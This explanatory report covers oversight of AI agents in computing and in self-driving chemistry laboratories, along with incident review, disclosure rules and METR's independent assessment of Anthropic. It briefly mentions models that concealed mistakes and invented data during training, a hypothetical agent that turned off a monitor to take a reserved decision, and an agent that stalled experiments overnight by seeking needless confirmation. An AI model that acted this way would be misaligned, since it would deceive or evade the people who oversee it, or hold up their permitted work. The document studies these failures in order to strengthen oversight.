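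Investigators should distinguish weak security from unexpected model ability, because the remedies differ. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blames both insufficient controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. A laboratory can fix a faulty network rule quickly, but if a model can do far more than its tests suggested, the laboratory has to reconsider every approval that relied on those tests.

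OpenAI's September guidelines make investigating misalignment incidents part of the safety case for training. This is sensible, because a finding may undermine the safety argument for runs that had no incident. At the example lab, the investigator could list the failed assumptions and search the records for every active approval that depends on them. The investigator should also ask why no trigger fired earlier. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. A trigger based on scores could easily miss both, since invented data can produce a result well within the declared range.

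## How chemistry and materials laboratories approve and stop autonomous experiments

A hold can stop a computing job within seconds, but in a chemistry laboratory a mixture can keep heating after the software stops, and a robot that stops moving may still be holding an open bottle. Self-driving laboratories therefore need safeguards that work when no reviewer is watching. They also need a way to approve overnight work. One solution is for a person to approve a campaign, which is what chemists call a research programme, and let an agent choose experiments within the campaign's limits.

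### What can go wrong

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for keeping self-driving laboratories within safe limits, lists several kinds of accident that laboratories have reported. Reactions run under conditions that AI recommended released more heat than the cooling system could remove. Robots hit objects that their sensors or maps had missed. Software mistook one material for another and combined incompatible chemicals. In biological work, departures from the procedure weakened containment. The list gives no frequencies, so it is little help in deciding which hazard deserves the most attention.

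Mobile robots add their own hazards. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PREVENT* that the laser scanners these robots navigate with cannot detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill on the floor. The robots also carry lithium batteries, which can explode in a fire.

A measurement error can become a safety problem. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis with an unwanted by-product that had the same mass as the intended compound, so the mass spectrometer could not tell them apart. The system treated the step as successful and continued, which produced a complex mixture. The error mainly ruined the experiment, but a later step could have been dangerous with the wrong chemical in the flask. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

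These accidents are hard to prevent by checking code, because a command can be perfectly valid and still dangerous. "Add 50 millilitres of B to A" is a correct instruction whatever A and B are. Laboratories therefore combine several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument interlock | A furnace that cannot heat while its door is open | Harm within the instrument's normal range |
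| Chemical rules | A ban on combining listed substances | Reactions that nobody listed |
| Simulation before execution | A virtual run that reveals an overfilled container | Effects that the simulation leaves out |
| Sensors | A camera that detects broken glass | Anything out of view or too fast to stop |
| Emergency stop | A button that halts the equipment | A reaction already under way |
| Human presence | A chemist who smells solvent | Anything that happens when the room is empty |

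*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* cites several works on such safeguards, including Leong and colleagues' 2025 review *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, and argues that it remains unclear how these safeguards should work together in one laboratory.

The simplest safeguards need no software. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, even if every computer has failed. Some processes leave people no time to react. In flash Joule heating, for example, an electric pulse heats a material to more than 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such work, *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting how much energy the equipment can release.

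### Limits that an agent cannot override

*Safe-SDL* describes the state of a laboratory as a list of numbers, *x*, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. Staff write each limit as a function *c*(*x*) that must not exceed zero. For a reactor that must stay at or below 80 °C, *c*(*x*) is *T* − 80, where *T* is the reactor's temperature in °C.

A reactor that is heating fast at 79 °C will probably overshoot, so the framework also restricts how quickly the laboratory may approach a limit. It does this with a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the remaining margin. In its simplest form, the rule is:

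d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *γ* sets how fast the margin may shrink. For the reactor, *h* is 80 − *T*. If *γ* is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise at up to 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, but only 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C. If an agent requests 5 °C a minute at 60 °C, the controller applies the closest permitted rate, 2 °C a minute. It leaves safe commands unchanged.

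This guarantees that the reactor stays within its limit only if the model of the reactor is accurate and the cooling is strong enough. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no setting will satisfy the rule. A mathematical proof can show that software enforces a limit correctly, but not that the limit is right. Such proofs also typically cover only a small fraction of a system's code.

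The framework therefore also checks each command before execution. The software logs the request, locks the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the change and tests the whole path against the limits. If the path is safe, the equipment carries out the command under monitoring, and the software confirms the result.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software blocks the step. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts this plan. The example illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence that it is reliable, especially for new reactions whose heat output nobody has measured.

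*Safe-SDL* would let a system move from continuous human monitoring to autonomous operation within fixed limits after it had completed enough operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. An incident would automatically move it back. This threshold is sensible for minor hazards but low for serious ones. By the rule of three, 300 operations without an incident show only that the incident rate is probably below 1%. A laboratory processing 40 samples a day could still have an incident every two or three days.

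### Testing a run on a virtual copy

Google researchers built VERID around a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory that software keeps up to date. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERID checks an agent's commands to a liquid-handling robot. Before the robot acts, software copies the twin's current state and runs the commands on the copy, tracking liquid volumes, pipette tips, container positions and elapsed time. It rejects plans that would draw from an empty well, overfill a container or pipette into a covered plate.

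In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent then switched to seven tips. A person reading the code could easily have missed the 0.8 mm difference.

The simulator did not model every physical effect. One procedure was supposed to halve a dye's concentration at each step, but the first attempt reduced it by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching the video found that dense dye was staying at the bottom of the wells and that some pipette tips were pressing against the well floors. After the agent raised the tips and changed its mixing method, the average factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

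VERID also has rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, but Delley and colleagues tested it with only food dye and water, so they could not tell whether those rules work. Their results support using VERID to check geometry and stocks, but a chemist still has to judge the reaction.

### Watching for hazards during a run

PREVENT, a system that researchers in Liverpool and Rostock built for a mobile robot, uses cameras and gas sensors to look for hazards that simulation cannot predict, such as a glove left on the floor. As the robot moves, one AI model checks the 70 cm of floor ahead for anything unusual while a sensor measures solvent vapour. If either detects a problem, the robot stops and a second model identifies it. The robot continues if the problem is harmless. Otherwise, it sends a picture to a person and waits for permission. The robot makes a similar check before picking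 up or putting down samples.

Each sensor made mistakes on its own. In the laboratory, the model that looked for anything unusual was right 92–97% of the time, and the gas sensor was right 88–90% of the time. Readings for spilled isopropanol, a common solvent, often fell below the alarm threshold. The full system had no misses or false alarms in 60 staged runs, 30 with a hazard and 30 without. But with only 30 hazardous runs, the true miss rate could be almost 10%.

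The checks made safe tasks 8%, 15% and 57% slower. That delay is reasonable where a failure would ruin a night's work, since the robot failed every hazardous run without the checks. But Veeramani and colleagues trained the models on about 5,000 pictures of these three tasks and would have to retrain them for other tasks.

Chemist Eye, from the same Liverpool group, uses cameras to detect people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to detect overheating equipment. It can warn people through loudspeakers, alert staff and move robots out of the way. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the system on recordings from their laboratory. The better of two AI models recognised missing lab coats with 97.5% accuracy and possible accidents with 97%.

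Even this accuracy could produce many false alarms. A camera that checked for lab coats once a minute and was wrong 2.5% of the time would raise about 36 false warnings a day in a room where everyone wore a coat.

Deciding where to send the robots was harder. The reported 95% success rate applies to the better model in each test, and only when software had already removed unsafe destinations from the list. With no list of destinations, the models succeeded in two to six of every ten trials and sometimes sent robots close to the fire. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions on their own but could usefully alert people. A laboratory could let the model raise the alarm and then respond by a fixed rule, such as stopping every robot that is not blocking an exit.

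### A campaign on a chemical analyser

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) describes how researchers in Toronto let an agent run measurements on a real instrument. They wanted to know which of six oxidant systems, and what dose, would produce the most of an orange dye from a simple starting material. The agent proposed the experiment and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared 24 reactions and four controls by hand in separate wells of a plastic plate.

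The agent's job was to measure the wells on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. Each measurement, called an injection, uses a tiny amount of liquid from one well. The process had five steps:

1. The agent drafted the campaign's limits, including the objective, the permitted wells, the measurement method, the volume per injection and the maximum number of injections.
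2. A researcher approved the limits and separately turned on a switch that lets the agent act.
3. The agent chose a well and submitted a request.
4. Software on two computers checked the request against the limits and the state of the instrument.
5. The instrument ran the sample, the agent analysed the result, and the cycle began again.

The agent could not send commands directly to the instrument or approve its own campaign. It submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results during one stretch of eight hours and 27 minutes in which no researcher sent it a message. At 15 minutes each, approving the campaign's 20 injections would have taken a person five hours, some of them in the middle of the night.

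The measurements were good. Potassium permanganate clearly produced the most dye, and a separate analysis with the manufacturer's software gave the same result. The agent also flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed, and chemists confirmed its judgement.

The agent made 465 tool calls, of which the software refused or deferred 12:

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
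|---|---|---|
| The same call repeated | 3 | An endless loop of submissions |
| Well already waiting | 3 | Paying for the same measurement twice |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | Two sets of limits for one experiment |
| Instrument in use by another session | 2 | Conflicting commands |
| Agent's switch turned off | 1 | An injection before a person allowed it |
| Instrument's queue full | 1 | More jobs than the instrument could hold |

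All 12 rejected requests came in the first 52 minutes. None involved an unapproved method or an exceeded budget, and the software approved no such requests. The agent apparently never tried to break those limits, so the campaign did not test how well the software enforces them. A laboratory should test the checks with a few forbidden requests before relying on them.

The researchers report several gaps. About 20 minutes after the approval, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so somebody wrote the new limit directly into the database, bypassing the approval step. This did no harm, and the agent used exactly 20 injections. But a limit that someone can change in the database is only as secure as access to the database. The software should require a new approval for any change and should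 not run a campaign if its limits differ from the approved version.

The campaign's budget also did not cover 11 of the agent's 31 injections. The agent made these before the campaign began, which it could do because the switch also allows it to submit single measurements. A laboratory should set a separate budget for such preliminary work.

Nobody used the emergency stop while the real instrument was running. The stop blocks new submissions but does not interrupt an injection already under way. Letting a measurement finish is usually harmless, since the separation takes only seven minutes. The same design would be dangerous for a furnace or a pump. A laboratory can test its emergency stop with samples that contain only solvent, and should time how long each device takes to become safe.

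The injection budget affected the agent's choices as well as its costs. In simulated campaigns that reused the measurements, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But when it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st. The researchers tested that budget only once, but the result is a reason to choose a limit carefully instead of adding a generous margin.

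### Judging whether the chemistry is dangerous

The Toronto checks determine whether the agent may use the instrument, but not whether the proposed experiment is hazardous. In this campaign, chemists reviewed the design and people mixed the ingredients. If an agent also controlled the mixing, the same software could approve an experiment that would start a fire, provided the request used the right method and stayed within budget.

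*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* suggests adding a chemical-safety agent, such as El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before a person approves the campaign's limits. The approver would then see warnings about the reaction beside the number of injections. For the dye experiment, a useful assessment would cover the toxicity of the ingredients, the effect of combining strong oxidants with an organic solvent, and the largest safe volume.

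As a reaction's volume increases, the heat it produces grows faster than the surface that carries the heat away. Each reaction had a volume of 0.2 millilitres. A litre of the same mixture would produce 5,000 times as much heat, but a container of the same shape would have only about 290 times the surface area, so each square centimetre would have to carry away about 17 times as much heat. An approval that lists permitted chemicals but no maximum quantity leaves out one of the main causes of danger.

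A safety agent can be wrong, and *Safe-SDL* cites tests in which AI models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. The agent's warnings should lead to closer review, but its judgement that an experiment is safe should not replace the chemist's. Fixed rules can cover many known hazards more reliably. ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and uses the international hazard classification to screen for explosives.

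A laboratory with a limited set of ingredients can also do much of the review in advance. Twelve powders, for example, form 66 pairs. A chemist who spent five minutes on each pair could review them all in five and a half hours, and software could enforce the chemist's decisions in every later campaign. Reviewing all 220 combinations of three would take about another 18 hours. This works much less well for a laboratory that makes new compounds, because their behavior may be unknown.

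### Reaching a safe state

Stopping a chemical process safely often takes more than turning everything off. If a reaction needs constant cooling, switching off the coolant pump could cause an accident. Each step therefore needs a safe state, such as a low temperature with the stirrer still running, and the equipment must be able to reach that state without the agent.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose software that would continuously check how close an experiment is to its limits, including during long waits for a reaction or for cooling. Their measure is the smallest of several margins:

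*m* = min{(*T*max − *T*)/*s*₁, (*F*max − *F*)/*s*₂, (*d* − *d*min)/*s*₃}

*T* is temperature, *F* is the force with which a robot touches something, and *d* is the robot's distance from protected glassware. The divisors *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ put the three on a common scale. Suppose a reactor is 6 °C below its limit, the force is 4 newtons below its limit, and the robot is 10 mm farther from the glassware than the minimum distance. With divisors of 20 °C, 10 newtons and 50 mm, the margins are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so *m*, the smallest margin, is 0.2. If the laboratory requires *m* to be at least 0.1, the run may continue.

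If *m* falls too low, the software blocks further commands and starts the planned safe response. It does the same when a sensor reading is missing or out of date, because a thermometer that stopped reporting at 60 °C would otherwise make an overheating reactor look safe.

The proposal also requires each device's description to mark irreversible operations. The software can then request a higher level of approval for them or forbid automatic retries. Each command carries a unique key, so a message resent after a network fault does not make a pump add the same chemical twice. The software also distinguishes commands that a device has accepted from those it has completed, because a heater that has accepted an instruction to reach 100 °C may still be cold.

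The system would link each proposal, safety decision, command and measurement to the events that caused it, so investigators could tell whether the agent proposed something wrong, the safety software blocked it or the device failed. The record would include differences between the devices' clocks, because the order in which messages arrive does not prove which event happened first.

Most of Zhang and colleagues' system is still a design. They have built initial control and logging software but have not finished testing the system's safety on hardware. They also say that chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside the written limits need separate controls and human approval.

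### Working overnight

The A-Lab in Berkeley makes and tests new materials around the clock, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and a graduate student receives an alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

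This arrangement suits faults that stop the work without making it dangerous, since someone at home can reset a robot but can't clean up a toxic spill. It also depends on the equipment detecting the fault, as it would with a jammed rack. In 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. No alarm flagged the wrong interpretation of the results, and the researchers later corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new.

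Laboratories have often had to build their own connections between agents and instruments. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, announced in August 2026, introduces a common specification for these connections. It lets agents operate several devices in parallel, such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid dispensers. Anthropic opened the preview to a first group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

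*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai, compares the early users' reports. Under the standard, the software that controls a device also enforces its limits, so an agent cannot exceed the permitted laser power even if it misunderstands its instructions. In a kind of test that the Toronto campaign lacked, a team at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved.

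In the same team's next run, the agent measured how a dye's signal changed with concentration and judged the result too poor to use. It discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and repeated the experiment without asking anyone. The team had intended it to make such decisions, and an expert would probably have agreed with this one. But if the plate had held a rare sample instead of dye, the same decision could have destroyed irreplaceable material while all the equipment stayed within its limits. An approval should therefore state which settings the agent may change and how much material it may use up.

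At QuEra, a quantum computing company, the agent often stopped to ask for confirmation of actions it considered slightly risky, and some experiments waited all night for an answer. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. A laboratory can avoid many of these delays by approving routine actions in advance and having the agent ask about the rest before staff go home.

Automatic retries are a poor candidate for advance approval because repeating a failed physical step can make the original problem worse, while rerunning a failed computing job usually wastes only processor time. At Genentech, a biotechnology company, bubbles in a thick protein solution caused an error. The agent repeated the operation in the same well, which created more bubbles. Researchers had to explain to the agent that the problem was physical and that it should use a clean well and mix less.

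### How physical laboratories differ from computing clusters

| | Computing cluster | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Thousands of jobs at once | Limited by instruments and materials |
| Known hazards | Few established lists of dangerous model abilities | Safety data and standard hazard classes for common chemicals |
| Stopping | Cancel the job | Bring every device to a safe state |
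| Undoing a mistake | Delete the output, if it has not left the cluster | Often impossible after a spill, an injury or the loss of a sample |
| Observing the work | Logs can record nearly every action | Sensors cover only part of the room |

The slower pace leaves reviewers more time for each experiment. But if each sample depends on the previous result, reviewers can't check the overnight experiments in advance. They have to set the campaign's limits in the afternoon and read the results in the morning.

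Launching an experiment by default when no reviewer answers is much riskier in a physical laboratory, because nobody can take back a chemical that a robot has already added. If a request goes unanswered, the equipment should be left in its safe state.

Several practices from chemistry would work well on a computing cluster. Limits belong in systems that the agent cannot change, such as an interlock or a scheduler. Staff can mark irreversible actions, such as sending a message outside the laboratory, and forbid automatic retries. A trial run on a copy of the current system can reveal a missing file or an exhausted budget before the real job begins. If an agent causes an incident, staff can reduce its autonomy until someone finds the cause.

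Self-driving laboratories can adopt planted faults and random audits from computing. The faults must be physically harmless, such as a missing plate, a mislabelled bottle of water or an unplugged sensor. A laboratory should repeat these tests whenever it changes the agent's model or an instrument, and should run one at night, when the person who receives the alert is at home.

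## What to report to outsiders, and who checks it

A laboratory can plant faults, audit random runs and rehearse its emergency stops, and then do nothing about the results. Someone at the laboratory therefore has to be accountable for the review system, and outsiders need a way to check whether it works.

### Who answers for the review system

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, and an automated laboratory can do the same. Research managers run the system by making sure that agents file proper declarations, reviewers have enough time and everyone respects a hold. A risk team challenges the managers and can refuse or stop their work. Internal auditors test the whole system and report to a committee of the board. The auditors should not write the rules they test, and a small laboratory may need an outside auditor.

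The people whose experiments the system delays should not set its thresholds alone, because they experience every delay but see few of the harms. Suppose research managers at the example lab want to raise the alarm threshold for the 40 individually approved experiments from two standard deviations to three. False alarms would fall from nearly two a day to one every nine days, which the managers would notice at once. But the share of real surprises missed would rise from 16% to 50%, and nobody would notice until a missed one caused trouble, perhaps for people outside the lab.

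A risk function working alone could set the threshold too strictly, since it loses little when research stalls. So managers should be able to propose a change and show how the current threshold hinders their work. The head of research risk decides, and the board committee hears appeals. The stricter of the current and proposed thresholds applies until the decision is final.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, allows changes to be proposed by the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of security, compliance and legal affairs, and executive leadership. It does not name research managers as such. Material changes go to a board committee, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Executives want fast research too, so the board committee and the published reasons are more important safeguards than leaving research managers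 off the list.

### What current rules require

The main rules cover developers of the most advanced AI models, so they don't apply to most automated laboratories, including the example lab. Even for those developers, the rules deal more with released products than with research.

California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Chan and colleagues quote a clause that requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities. But the requirement to describe an approach doesn't set a minimum amount of human review.

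New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. It requires safety and security protocols and, like the California law, incident reports.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is law. Signatories commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. OpenAI updates such a report if something materially undermines its case for accepting a model's risks, such as a serious incident or a riskier use of the model in OpenAI's own systems. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and in that time the example lab's agents would run about 260,000 experiments.

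OpenAI uses one framework for both California and the EU, and reads its duties on internal use narrowly. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. Its definition of severe harm includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Wasted compute and most corrupted results would fall far below that threshold.

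The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, goes further into internal research but is voluntary. President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
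2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

In Mascellino's account, the layers don't require anyone to report incidents to the government or the public, and they don't specify which decisions people must make or who sets the thresholds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

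The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until they agree on standards, each company's auditor may judge the controls differently. The accord also allows that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to agents. A company could comply with all of these rules while people read almost none of its agents' work.

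### Proposals for more disclosure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects oversight. One is a list of what agents may do and how much human approval each action needs. The actions could include changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, and the company would record notable exceptions to its usual rule. Making the list takes little extra work because a company has to decide these permissions anyway. But it covers only formal permissions, and managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

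Another measure would be a short survey on AI's actual part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run. Each time staff signed off such a decision, they would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. The answers would be subjective, and researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Still, if AI's part in these decisions grew while defects in its work became more common, the company would have good reason to worry.

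Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, want to focus less on how much work agents do and more on what people still control. Their first layer of disclosure covers review. Companies would report the share of planted faults that both monitors and people miss, and the time from an agent's action until a person repairs the damage. They would separately count flags that AI resolved without human review. Anthropic has disclosed that people almost always review a selected transcript within a week of its creation, but that figure doesn't include the time to repair any damage.

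The second layer, on decisions, covers agents' autonomy, their compute and access, and the decisions reserved for humans, including any that an agent made anyway. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, a US government standards centre, to turn these measures into a common standard. Companies could then publish the results or share them confidentially with the government.

Chan and colleagues' measures would help outsiders follow automation across the industry, while Apollo's are better for judging whether one company's review works. The miss rate is the best single figure to ask for, because a permission list can look strict even if reviewers approve everything.

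California may require part of this. On November 16, 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, similar to what Anthropic already publishes voluntarily. The recommendation went to the governor and is not yet law. To be useful, the reports would need to break the levels down by type of task and identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

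Representative Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on July 23, 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would require safety frameworks nationally and give the commerce secretary emergency powers. Like California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, it aims to establish independent verification organisations. These organisations could matter more to risk review than another published framework, because someone other than the company would check its claims.

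### A one-page report

The example lab could publish this page every quarter:

| Subject | Result over 13 weeks |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Agents ran 130,000. People approved 2,600 individually and the rest through 260 programmes. |
| Allowed without further approval | Runs of up to 50 GPU-hours inside an approved programme |
| Never allowed without a person | Training above 10,000 GPU-hours in total, or any change to monitoring |
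| Compute at agents' discretion | 12,000 GPU-hours on the last day |
| Research led entirely by agents | 3 of 25 lines of research |
| Random audits | 9 of 780 programme runs were faulty (1.2%). The true rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.5%. |
| Planted faults | Reviewers missed 35 of 130 (27%) in individually reviewed experiments |
| Urgent alarms | 14. From the agent's action to a stopped run took 6 minutes in the median case and 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest. |
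| Reserved decisions | People took 52 and rejected the agent's recommendation in 6. An agent took one, by turning off a monitor for 40 minutes. |
| Changes to thresholds | One tightened, none relaxed |
| Checks | Internal auditors recalculated every figure. An outside evaluator repeated 50 audits and disagreed with 2. |
| Left out | The subjects of two programmes. The evaluator read both files and found that they change none of these figures. |

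A fault rate of 1.2% means about 1,500 faulty runs among the 127,400 in programmes, of which the random audits found nine. The slowest alarm is more informative than the median, because a single run that continues for hours can do most of the quarter's damage. The lab should also publish its definitions of a fault, an urgent alarm and a line of research, and keep them the same from quarter to quarter.

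Publishing the page would embarrass the lab, and a rival that published nothing might look safer. This is the best argument for requiring such reports, at least from companies whose mistakes could harm many people. The lab would also still need to report incidents promptly. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their own measures record automation that has already happened, so there may be less time to act by the time the figures look bad.

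### Objections to publishing

Companies object that such figures reveal trade secrets, and some of them do. Chan and colleagues rate compute allocation and AI's part in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, since both can reveal strategy. They suggest giving such figures to governments in confidence, or publishing only totals for the industry. Industry-wide figures protect secrets but hide how badly the worst company is doing. If four companies miss 10% of planted faults and a fifth misses 60%, the average is 20%, which looks tolerable. Permission lists are easier to publish, because a summary such as "agents cannot change production code without approval" reveals little.

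Companies may also improve a measure without improving their review. The simplest way to lower a miss rate is to plant faults that are easier to find. A company could also shorten its review times by letting AI close the difficult flags, which is why the separate count matters. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. An outside evaluator can prevent some of this by choosing the planted faults and drawing the audit sample. The evaluator should also change the kinds of fault each quarter so that reviewers can't prepare for them.

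The third objection is that the figures cannot be compared between companies, and at present it is largely correct. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same list of research tasks, but OpenAI publishes how often agents succeed at each kind of task, while Anthropic publishes how much of the work agents lead. "Human review" can also mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit, depending on the company. Until companies share definitions, a company's figures are best compared with its own earlier ones. To compare reviewers fairly, one evaluator could plant the same set of faults at several companies.

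### How independent checking worked at Anthropic

Pistillo and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, the most extensive independent one so far. It measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how well people review that research, but it is a good test of what outside evaluators can establish and publish.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29, and that they conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

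Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

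The check still showed the public how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, which the company's public risk report of August 2026 had not. That report described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

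METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

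However, outsiders cannot repeat METR's reasoning, which is a serious weakness here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the benchmark analysis that METR could publish gives a speedup of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it is calculated. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence they can't see. They also depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation, since the planned check of compute for safety work was dropped midway.

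The assessment therefore works as a check on whether a company's public claims match its private ones, but it doesn't provide evidence that others can examine. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. Under a better arrangement, the scope would be published before work starts, every later change to it would be explained, and a government body could read the unredacted evidence. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. If two of them read the same secret evidence separately, they could at least tell the public whether they agree.
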